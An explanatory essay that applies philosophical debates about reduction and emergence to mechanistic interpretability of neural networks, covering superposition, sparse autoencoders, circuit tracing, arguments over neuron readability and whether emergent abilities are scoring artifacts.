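# Reductionism and Emergence in Debates over Mechanistic Interpretability

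## What do reduction and emergence mean, and how do they apply to neural networks?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a trained neural network's behavior by its internal causes. Researchers disagree about where to begin. Some work bottom-up, identifying small components of the network, finding out what each one does, and combining the results. Others work top-down, starting from the network's behavior or from high-level concepts such as honesty and looking for corresponding patterns across the whole network. Both camps borrow arguments from a much older debate in the philosophy of science about reduction and emergence. Reduction means explaining the laws or behavior described at one level by those of a lower level. Emergence is the appearance in a whole of properties that its parts lack.

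### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, so no programmer writes down a method for the task.

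A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, the activations for one input are a list of 1,000 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A feature is a neuron, or a direction in that space, that researchers take to represent something in the input or the task. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of the field by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), gives the example of a curve detector in an image network, which responds to pictures containing a curve. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a task, as when curve detectors feed later neurons that respond to more complex shapes. Neurons and features rarely match one to one. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this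 happens because networks store more features than they have neurons.

Researchers can study a neural network by observing its activations or by intervening on them. They may observe that a neuron is active whenever a curve appears, but the rest of the network might not use that neuron. To test whether it does, they can change the neuron's activation, for example by setting it to zero, and see what happens to the output.

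### Nagel's model of reduction

The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the classic account of reduction in *The Structure of Science* (1961). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* explains that, on this account, a higher-level theory reduces to a lower-level one when its laws follow logically from the lower-level laws, given some auxiliary assumptions. Often the higher-level theory contains a term that the lower-level theory lacks. The derivation then needs a bridge law, a statement linking the two vocabularies.

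The usual example is a gas in a box. Each molecule that bounces off a wall gives it a small push. If the molecules move equally in all directions and exert no forces on one another between collisions, Newtonian mechanics yields, on adding up the pushes,

pV = (2/3) N (½m⟨v²⟩)

Here p is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, m the mass of each, and ⟨v²⟩ the average of their squared speeds, so that ½m⟨v²⟩ is the mean kinetic energy of a molecule. The law to be explained belongs to thermodynamics, the theory of heat:

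pV = NkT

where T is absolute temperature and k is a constant of nature. Temperature appears nowhere in the mechanics, so logic alone cannot lead from the first equation to the second. The bridge law closes the gap:

½m⟨v²⟩ = (3/2)kT

Substituting it into the first equation gives pV = (2/3)N × (3/2)kT = NkT.

*The Reduction of Theories*, Eric Anderson's course slides on Nagel's chapter, reviews Nagel's options for what kind of statement the bridge law is. The law cannot be true by meaning alone, because "temperature" in thermodynamics implies nothing about molecules. It can be a convention for measuring kinetic energy or a factual hypothesis that experiments could refute, depending on how the theory is presented. Either way, someone has to introduce and defend it. Kuipers (1982) pointed out that the derivation works equally well in reverse, since the gas law and the bridge law together yield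 the kinetic equation. Deduction alone therefore does not show which level explains the other.

The model applies well to neural networks. Suppose someone proposes that a chatbot refuses a request whenever it classifies the request as harmful. A description of the network's weights and activations doesn't include the term "harmful". A claim that some direction in activation space represents harmfulness would link the term to the activations, so it would act as a bridge law and need the same kind of evidence. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" sometimes for the thing inside the network and sometimes for the property of the input. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Conflating them obscures the link between them, which is what most needs testing.

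Nagel thought that a phenomenon remains real after it has been reduced. Headaches, for example, will be no less real if physiologists one day state the exact conditions under which they occur. Nagel also thought that the possibility and value of a reduction depend on the state of the sciences at the time. Thermodynamics reduces to nineteenth-century mechanics but not to eighteenth-century mechanics, and a young science may gain little from reduction. Nagel complained that people argue about such questions of research strategy as if they concerned the "ultimate and immutable structure of the universe". The same complaint could be made about much of the argument over interpretability.

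### Two objections, and what remains

Paul Feyerabend, in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), attacked the requirement of logical derivation. Galileo held that a stone near the ground falls with constant acceleration. In Newton's theory, the acceleration increases slightly as the stone falls, because it depends on the distance from the center of the earth. The change over 100 meters is only about 0.003 percent, but it makes the two laws inconsistent, so Newton's theory implies a law that only approximates Galileo's. Feyerabend rejected the reply that explanations may be approximate, because strict deduction had been the core of the orthodox theory and "approximation" was too vague to replace it.

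Nagel later allowed approximations among the auxiliary assumptions. Kenneth Schaffner's 1967 revision better answers the charge of vagueness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it requires deriving a corrected form of the old law, showing that it closely resembles the original, and explaining why the original worked as well as it did. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, defend Nagel's approach as the right analysis and argue that none of the standard objections is decisive. Schaffner's revision works for falling stones because we can calculate the error from the height of the drop and the radius of the earth. Explanations of neural networks are nearly always approximate too, but they rarely come with a formula for the error. This doesn't disqualify them, but by Schaffner's standard an account that reproduces most of a network's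 behavior is incomplete without an explanation of the rest.

The other objection concerns bridge laws. Fodor's example in *Special Sciences* (1974) is Gresham's law, the economic principle that, roughly, bad money drives out good. Every monetary exchange is a physical event, but some involve strings of wampum (shell beads), others dollar bills, and others a signature on a check. A physical description covering all of them would be a long list of alternatives with nothing physical in common, and that list would not appear in any law of physics. This is an example of multiple realizability, in which different lower-level arrangements can produce the same higher-level property or function. Fodor concluded that one can accept that every event is physical and still deny that economics or psychology reduces to physics. Similarly, every step in a neural network's behavior is arithmetic, but it does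 not follow that "refusing a harmful request" matches any tidy category of arithmetic.

Fodor's standard for reduction is too strict, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* notes that temperature is realized differently in gases, in plasmas, and in solids, where a lattice holds the molecules in place, and that even a vacuum, which has no molecules, can have a temperature. Yet philosophers treat temperature as a textbook case of reduction. David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim concluded that reductions can be local, with one bridge law for each kind of system. So a researcher could explain how one network adds numbers without making any claim about how networks in general do it.

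Local reduction has a limit. The philosopher Terence Horgan suggested that a single mental state might have different physical realizations within one brain, even at one moment. If a network did the same job through different circuits on different inputs, each local reduction would cover only some inputs, and together they would be closer to a list of cases. Only experiments can determine how often networks do this.

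Even where realizations vary, the details may be worth knowing. Hilary Putnam argued that shape and size explain why a square peg won't fit in a round hole, and that a description of the peg's molecules would explain it terribly or not at all. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, replied that an explanation can include more detail than people want and still explain. If different brands of cigarettes contain different carcinogens, the chemistry still helps explain why smokers get cancer. Sober's argument is stronger, though Putnam was right that the molecular explanation covers fewer cases. Whether detail or generality matters more depends on the task. An engineer repairing one faulty network needs to know how that network produces the fault, while someone predicting what the next ten networks will do has more use for a generalization that holds when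 the details change.

### Anderson's "More Is Different"

*More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972), a short essay by the physicist P. W. Anderson, is the text that scientists most often bring to this debate. Advocates of representation engineering, a top-down approach, have also drawn on it. Anderson accepted without reservation that ordinary matter, including minds and bodies, obeys one set of basic laws, though the essay is easy to mistake for an attack on reductionism. Anderson rejected what he called constructionism, the further belief that someone who has the laws can use them to rebuild the world. He argued that new properties appear at each level of complexity, and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other.

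The argument rests on an idea called broken symmetry, which Anderson introduced with the ammonia molecule. Chemists draw ammonia as a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. A molecule with this shape should be negative at one end and positive at the other. But the relevant laws of quantum mechanics treat a structure and its mirror image alike, which implies that no state that stays the same over time can have such a charge imbalance. Both descriptions are correct. The nitrogen passes back and forth through the triangle of hydrogens, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second, and the unchanging state is an equal mixture of the upright and inverted pyramids.

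Heavier molecules obey the same laws but turn inside out more slowly, or not at all. Hydrogen phosphide, twice as heavy as ammonia, inverts at a tenth of ammonia's rate. Nobody has seen phosphorus trifluoride invert at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never inverts, and all the sugar that living things make spirals in the same direction. Anderson writes that at this point the symmetry laws "have been, not repealed, but broken". The basic laws still favor neither hand, but a chemist has to describe a molecule of this size by its handedness.

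Anderson then challenged readers to predict from quantum mechanics that an ammonia molecule flips, without first imagining it as a pyramid. People need the higher-level picture to carry out the derivation. Even after physicists had every law they needed, they took 30 years to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold materials.

Both camps in interpretability can find support in Anderson's essay. It gives good reason to expect that a complete list of a network's weights will not by itself provide an understanding of the network. But Anderson distinguished synthesis, which builds up from laws, from analysis, which takes a known whole apart. He expected synthesis to be "all but impossible" but thought analysis could be fruitful "in all kinds of ways", and one of his examples was the reduction of genetics to biochemistry. Dissecting a trained network is analysis,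 and his warning about synthesis applies to the later step, in which researchers combine their local findings into an account of the whole. Anderson also doubted whether the way complexity arises in simple physical systems has any useful parallel in truly complex biological and cultural ones, so broken symmetry should not count as evidence about networks unless it is independently shown to apply to them.

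### Weak and strong emergence

Strong emergence is behavior of a whole that does not follow from its parts even in principle. The philosopher C. D. Broad defended a version of it in 1925. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, he held that no one could deduce the characteristic properties of certain wholes, however much they knew about the parts in isolation or in other combinations. Weak emergence is behavior that does follow from the parts but is hard to predict or describe from them. People often confuse the two. In *Varieties of Emergence*, David Chalmers found that the papers for one workshop were about evenly divided between them.

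Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, called weak emergence "innocent" and listed connectionist modelling, the study of networks of neuron-like units, among the fields where it is commonplace. On Bedau's definition, as *Strengthening Weak Emergence* restates it, a state of the whole is weakly emergent if simulation is the only way to derive it from the starting state and the rules. A standard illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule about their neighbors. Often the only way to learn whether a pattern will die out is to run the rule step by step. Some critics object that this definition describes only the limits of human knowledge, not the system itself. The objection matters little for interpretability, where the debate is about what humans can know.

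A network's behavior cannot be strongly emergent, because its output follows from the weights, the input, the arithmetic and any random numbers used along the way. A researcher with enough computing power can check this by running the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the researcher to a physicist who knows every fundamental particle and force and can move each atom at will. Because networks remain hard to understand even with this knowledge and control, they call them an exemplar of "the pitfalls of reductionism". Anderson's terms describe the situation better, since reductionism holds for networks about as completely as it holds for anything, but constructionism fails.

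The dispute is over what people can usefully derive. They want a description, far shorter than the weights, that lets them predict the network's behavior on inputs they have not tried. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat explanation as this kind of compression, but add that the compressed form must help somebody understand. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the original but no clearer. Research of this kind assumes what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalize to new cases. If a behavior is weakly emergent in Bedau's strict sense, it has no short derivation from the components. Someone who watched many runs might still spot a regularity in it, so emergence leaves room for top-down research.

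*Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a long review by a physicist, uses a looser definition, under which a property is emergent whenever the whole has it and the individual parts do not. Shininess is emergent in this sense because a piece of gold is shiny and a gold atom is not. Nearly everything a language model does is also emergent by this standard, since no single neuron translates French, so calling a behavior emergent implies nothing about how to study it. McKenzie's more useful advice is to look for an intermediate scale at which new entities appear that interact only weakly with one another. Features and circuits are candidates for such entities.

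### Mechanisms at several levels

Since about 2000, a group of philosophers often called the new mechanists has offered a way to explain wholes by their parts without having to derive laws. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver set out the program in a 2000 paper. In their view, a mechanism consists of parts and their activities, organized so that together they produce a phenomenon. Explaining the phenomenon means showing how the parts and activities produce it.

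Mechanisms nest inside one another. Williams and colleagues give the example of a nerve cell. Its firing can be a simple step in an account of some brain function, or it can be the thing to explain, in which case the account describes channels in the cell membrane opening and closing. Neither account is more mechanistic or more real than the other. On this view, the charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist is much weaker, because a mechanism's parts can be whole groups of neurons. The charge can still apply to a project that treats the smallest components as the only ones worth studying.

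Craver proposed a test, mutual manipulability, for deciding what belongs to a mechanism. Roughly, a part belongs if changing it changes the behavior of the whole, and if engaging the whole in that behavior changes what the part does. In a network that adds numbers, for example, altering a suspected component should disturb the sums, and giving the network a sum to do should change the component's activity. Both conditions are much easier to test in a network than in a brain. The second is less informative, because a new input changes activations almost everywhere. The first can also mislead, because disabling a component on which all processing depends will ruin the sums along with everything else. A convincing result therefore has to show an effect specific to addition.

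Williams and colleagues think researchers should stop assuming that a network has one correct division into parts, and should instead judge each division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network contains a definite explanation of its own behavior, which researchers' explanations can match or fail to match. The two positions are closer than they sound, because researchers may choose how finely to divide a network according to their purposes, and interventions can then still show that they have assigned a part the wrong role.

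The neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, from 1982, help specify what an explanation should match. The computational level is what the system computes and why. An adding system, for example, takes two numbers and returns their sum, which a shopkeeper needs to total a bill. The algorithmic level is how the system represents the numbers and the procedure it uses to combine them, such as writing them as decimal digits and carrying from right to left, or counting upward one at a time. The implementation level is the hardware, which might be gears, transistors or a child's fingers. Knowing one level doesn't determine the others. The same gears could carry out a different procedure, and a shopkeeper's till and a child can both add even though their hardware differs.

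A neural network's implementation level consists of the multiplications by its weights and the chips that perform them, and researchers already know essentially all of it. They often know the network's task too. The main thing they don't know is the procedure the network uses to perform that task. Tests of behavior narrow the possibilities, especially when they reveal characteristic errors, but two networks could give the same answer to every addition problem and still add in different ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore require a faithful explanation to match the network's activations layer by layer as well as its answers.

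## Can a large network be explained by its neurons, features and circuits?

The bottom-up program took shape in *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues about InceptionV1, a network that recognizes objects in photographs. They made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and that researchers can study and understand them rigorously. The second is that weights join features into circuits, which researchers can understand in the same way. The third, which they called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained for different tasks.

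One example is a neuron that detects cars. Neurons in the layer before it respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. The car neuron has positive weights from the window detectors in the upper part of its patch of the image and from the wheel detectors in the lower part. Anyone who knows what the earlier neurons detect can see from the weights that the network recognizes a car, roughly, as windows above wheels.

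In making these claims, Olah and colleagues were betting that many small findings like this would add up to an understanding of the whole network. Anderson thought that adding up local findings in this way was close to hopeless. Universality matters because without it researchers would have to start again with every new network. It predicts that separately trained networks will do the same job by similar means, so it is in effect a bet against multiple realizability. Olah and colleagues knew they might be wrong, and compared their claims to three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but his account of how cells form was badly wrong.

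### How five features can share two dimensions

InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. A polysemantic neuron like this makes circuits hard to read, because a strong weight from it to a later neuron might carry information about cats, cars or both. Olah and colleagues suspected superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) showed that very small networks learn it. Each network had to compress five numbers into two and then recover the five. When the five were rarely zero, a network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was zero 90 percent of the time, the network kept all five, as directions 72° apart around a circle.

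The features are A to E, in order around the circle. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the stored point lies along that feature's direction. If only A is on, the reading is 1 for A, cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for its neighbors B and E, and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 for C and D. The readings for B, C, D and E should all be 0. When two features are on, their readings add.

| Features on | A | B | C | D | E |
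|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A threshold fixes the case where only A is on. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and replaces negative results with zero, only A remains, at 0.69, which the network can scale back up to 1. When A and B are on, the same rule identifies the right two features but makes them about 45 percent too strong. When A and C are on, the rule fails completely because both fall below the threshold, and the only remaining feature is B, which is off.

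The scheme therefore depends on features rarely being active together. If each of five features is on for 1 percent of inputs, independently, two or more are active together on about one input in 1,000, and the occasional error does little harm. If each is on half the time, two or more are active together on 81 percent of inputs. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions, with much less interference between any two.

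If large networks do this, Olah and colleagues could still be right, but the parts would be directions rather than single neurons. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that large networks do this, because such neurons can arise in other ways. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes some of them. For example, two features could be at right angles to each other, so that they don't overlap, but at 45° to the two neurons that store them. Both neurons would then respond to both features.

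### Recovering the parts with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo superposition. It takes a list of activations x, computes a much longer list of feature strengths f, and tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimize

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. In the example above, a successful autoencoder would take the two stored numbers and return five feature strengths, most of them zero.

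Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found thousands of features, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. The method also worked on InceptionV1, where researchers had already found neurons that detect curves at various angles, with some angles missing. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that an autoencoder found detectors for some of the missing angles. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When they amplified it far beyond its normal range, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, so the feature influences the output.

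But the parts depend on the size of the autoencoder. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a small autoencoder had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger one, this feature was split into three, for letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary text. This effect is called feature splitting. Someone who judges a division into parts by its usefulness can accept it, as a geographer can use both countries and counties. It is a bigger problem for the claim that features are *fundamental* units, because the researcher chooses how many there will be.

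A plausible label is also weaker evidence than it looks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can yield believable explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. A feature found in a trained network should therefore be compared with what the same method finds in an untrained one.

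The most damaging result came from a practical test that Google DeepMind's interpretability team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) published in March 2025 as *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training examples. The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labeled examples how to weight and sum all the raw activations, and it was close to perfect even on the unfamiliar requests. The best single autoencoder feature was much worse. A classifier that combined several features could fit the training examples but did clearly worse on new kinds of request. The team then cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

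A probe has an advantage in this test because people have already chosen the concept it should look for and labeled examples of it. An autoencoder might still find a concept that nobody thought to label, which the test didn't measure. But a good list of a chatbot's features ought to include harmful intent in a usable form.

### Tracing one answer

Even a perfect list of features would not explain how they work together. Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in March 2025, are the most developed attempt to find out. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

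The main components of a language model are attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and MLP layers, which contain the neurons and process the information at each word. Both read from and add to a running list of numbers for each word, called the residual stream. The researchers first built a replacement model, in which a large set of sparse features substitutes for the MLP layers. They trained these features to predict what the MLP layers would add to the residual stream, so each feature represents a step in the computation, whereas an ordinary autoencoder feature only describes a state.

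The replacement makes mistakes, so to study one prompt, the researchers measure its error at every point and add the missing amount back. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and the direct effect of any feature on a later one can be calculated by multiplication. The graph records these effects, from the words of the prompt through the features to the next word. The researchers delete the weak links and group similar features by hand.

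Asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". In the graph, the word "Dallas" activates features for Texas, while "capital" activates features that push the model to name a capital city. Together these activate features that promote "Austin". The model seems to work out the state first and then its capital. Its answer alone could not show whether it did this or had simply memorized that Dallas goes with Austin.

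The researchers tested this account on the original model. They replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". With features for the Byzantine Empire, it answered "Constantinople". A memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not have produced these answers. The graph also contained a weaker direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the network used two routes at once. This is close to what Horgan described in brains.

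Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the published successes show only a small part of what the model does. The correction for errors guarantees the right output without explaining it, so where the error terms are large, the graphs leave part of the computation unexplained. The graphs also took the attention patterns as given, so they could not explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. In July 2025 Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues partly addressed this by breaking each attention score down into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two words.

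Lindsey and colleagues concede a good deal by invoking biology in their title. They think training, like evolution, follows simple principles but produces intricate results. They offer no short theory from which the Dallas result follows. Instead, they present a series of case studies, as an anatomist might, and leave open how far each one generalizes. They keep the central idea of the original bet, that features are the basic units of computation, as cells are of living things, but warn that "feature" is a much fuzzier notion than "cell". The hope in *Zoom In* was that findings about small parts would add up to an explanation of the whole network, and most of that work remains to be done.

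### Was superposition the wrong diagnosis?

Autoencoders and replacement models are both based on the assumption that neurons are the wrong parts to study. Cammarata had helped establish this assumption, but he disputed it in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence and can study a network's own neurons directly.

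According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape common to both. He also returned to the circuit that first suggested superposition, in which a car feature appeared to spread across a set of dog neurons. Superposition requires later neurons to recover the stored feature, as in the five-feature example, but he found nothing in InceptionV1 that recovers the car feature from those dog neurons.

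Cammarata's experiments with training are stronger evidence. The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. When he added newer architectural features but kept the size and training data the same, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If lack of room makes neurons combine unrelated things, the smallest networks should be the hardest to interpret. They were also interpretable, but their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. This makes superposition a poor explanation of InceptionV1's confusing neurons. It is less clear whether the result applies to language models, which have far more to store than an image classifier.

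For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job and 7 percent have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which in models of this type can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so a negative activation subtracts a multiple of the list, and the two signs can have different jobs. Counting them separately is reasonable, but it also raises the share that appear to have one job. A neuron that is positive for chess and negative for tax law would count as two clean poles, though in an older tally it would have been one polysemantic neuron.

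The figure also depends on the threshold below which the analyst ignores activations. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If the weak responses count, it responds to several related subjects. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from small samples that closer to 97 percent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He calls such scores rough pointers, and they are hard to compare with earlier ones. A 2023 OpenAI project that he started found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, but it studied a different model, with weaker tools and a different standard.

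It is also hard to decide which inputs count as related. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The history makes the connection convincing, but without it a determined analyst could find some link between almost any two inputs. A better test is to ask what a neuron contributes to the output, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) did in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of a Gospel (John the evangelist). It would look polysemantic if judged only by the inputs that activate it. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

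Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports. Three weeks later Goodfire supplied measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The study examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its groups of neurons for each word. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in those groups raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Using a description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Tigges and colleagues also switched a neuron off and put in activations simulated from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired. The 73 percent is more informative than the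 95 percent, because most random text has nothing to do with a given neuron and is easy to rule out. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, where interference would create too much noise. If that is right, the neurons could be readable even though features overlap in the residual stream between them.

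### From readable neurons to an explained network

According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be about right, because they measure different things. Cammarata counted the poles to which an analyst can assign a function, while Hilton was referring to how much of the model's inner workings people understand. Knowing that a neuron promotes "John" doesn't explain how the network recognized a question about the Gospels, or why it produced "John" rather than "Luke".

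That explanation involves many neurons at once. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally stand for related concepts. The number also grows with the size of the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in error and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token (a word or piece of a word). From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent to 21.5 percent, but the number rose about twentyfold. Even in Goodfire's test, the model kept 320 neurons in each layer, as well as a group that the researchers left untouched. Nobody can follow an explanation with thousands of readable steps per word without summarizing it further.

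The effects of the parts may not add up, either. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained directions that steer a model's behavior when added to its activations. One direction steered the model toward four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Two others each produced one behavior on their own, but adding them together produced an unrelated one. These results show that a label which is correct for a part on its own can mislead about what the part does in combination. Hewitt built the directions for this purpose, so they don't show that networks ordinarily work this way.

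Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). *Media Monitor* reports that he found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. On the evidence so far, he is right about the big picture. In Goodfire's test, simulation repairs the damage from one neuron at a time. A much harder test would replace all the neurons in a layer with simulations based on their descriptions and check whether the model still worked, since small errors in thousands of descriptions could compound. Descriptions that hold on ordinary text might also fail on the unusual inputs that produce unexpected behavior. Anticipating such behavior was an early aim of the field, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

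Readable neurons can be useful even when they don't explain the network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) detected harmful text using neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples, much as autoencoder features had in DeepMind's test. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that had undergone extra training. Labeling examples of those behaviors would have required already knowing what they were.

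## Can abilities that appear suddenly be explained by a network's parts?

Language models sometimes seem to gain an ability suddenly as they get bigger. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, adding three-digit numbers. Its accuracy was 1 percent with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights), 8 percent with 13 billion, and 80 percent with 175 billion. Jumps like this seem to challenge bottom-up research because they suggest that nothing about a larger network's abilities can be predicted from the parts of a smaller one.

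*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. One example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters, without a major change of architecture.

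Wei and colleagues define emergence by comparing large models with small ones, whereas emergence in philosophy concerns how a whole relates to its parts. An ability that improves steadily with size can still be very hard to derive from the weights, and one that appears abruptly may have a simple explanation in terms of parts. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word "emergence" for cases in which a network has formed new coarse-grained variables, meaning a few internal quantities that predict its behavior without the details of its weights, much as pressure and temperature do for a gas. A sudden jump in ability is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. For example, a computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds its last loop, but nobody would call the result emergent. On this view, only evidence from inside a network can settle whether an ability is emergent.

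### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens, a model gets each one right with probability p, and the answer counts only if every token is right. If errors are independent, which is roughly good enough here, the model scores p^L. For a ten-token answer:

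| Chance that each token is right | Average number of tokens right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |

The middle column shows steady progress, while in the last one the ability seems to appear suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits, and the jump became a smooth curve. When they added more test questions, even the small models scored above chance under the strict rule. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

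Wei and colleagues had already warned that strict scoring could hide gradual progress. In six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that models assigned increasing probability to the right answers well before their scores rose. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Jason Wei responded to the critique by arguing that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. That is fair from a user's point of view, since a sum with eight correct digits out of ten is useless. But in arguing this way, Wei effectively concedes that a sudden rise in the score need not reflect a sudden change inside the network, which is what matters for interpretability.

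In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer also said there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". That doesn't follow from his experiments, which compared scoring rules across models of different sizes but did not examine the parts of any model.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

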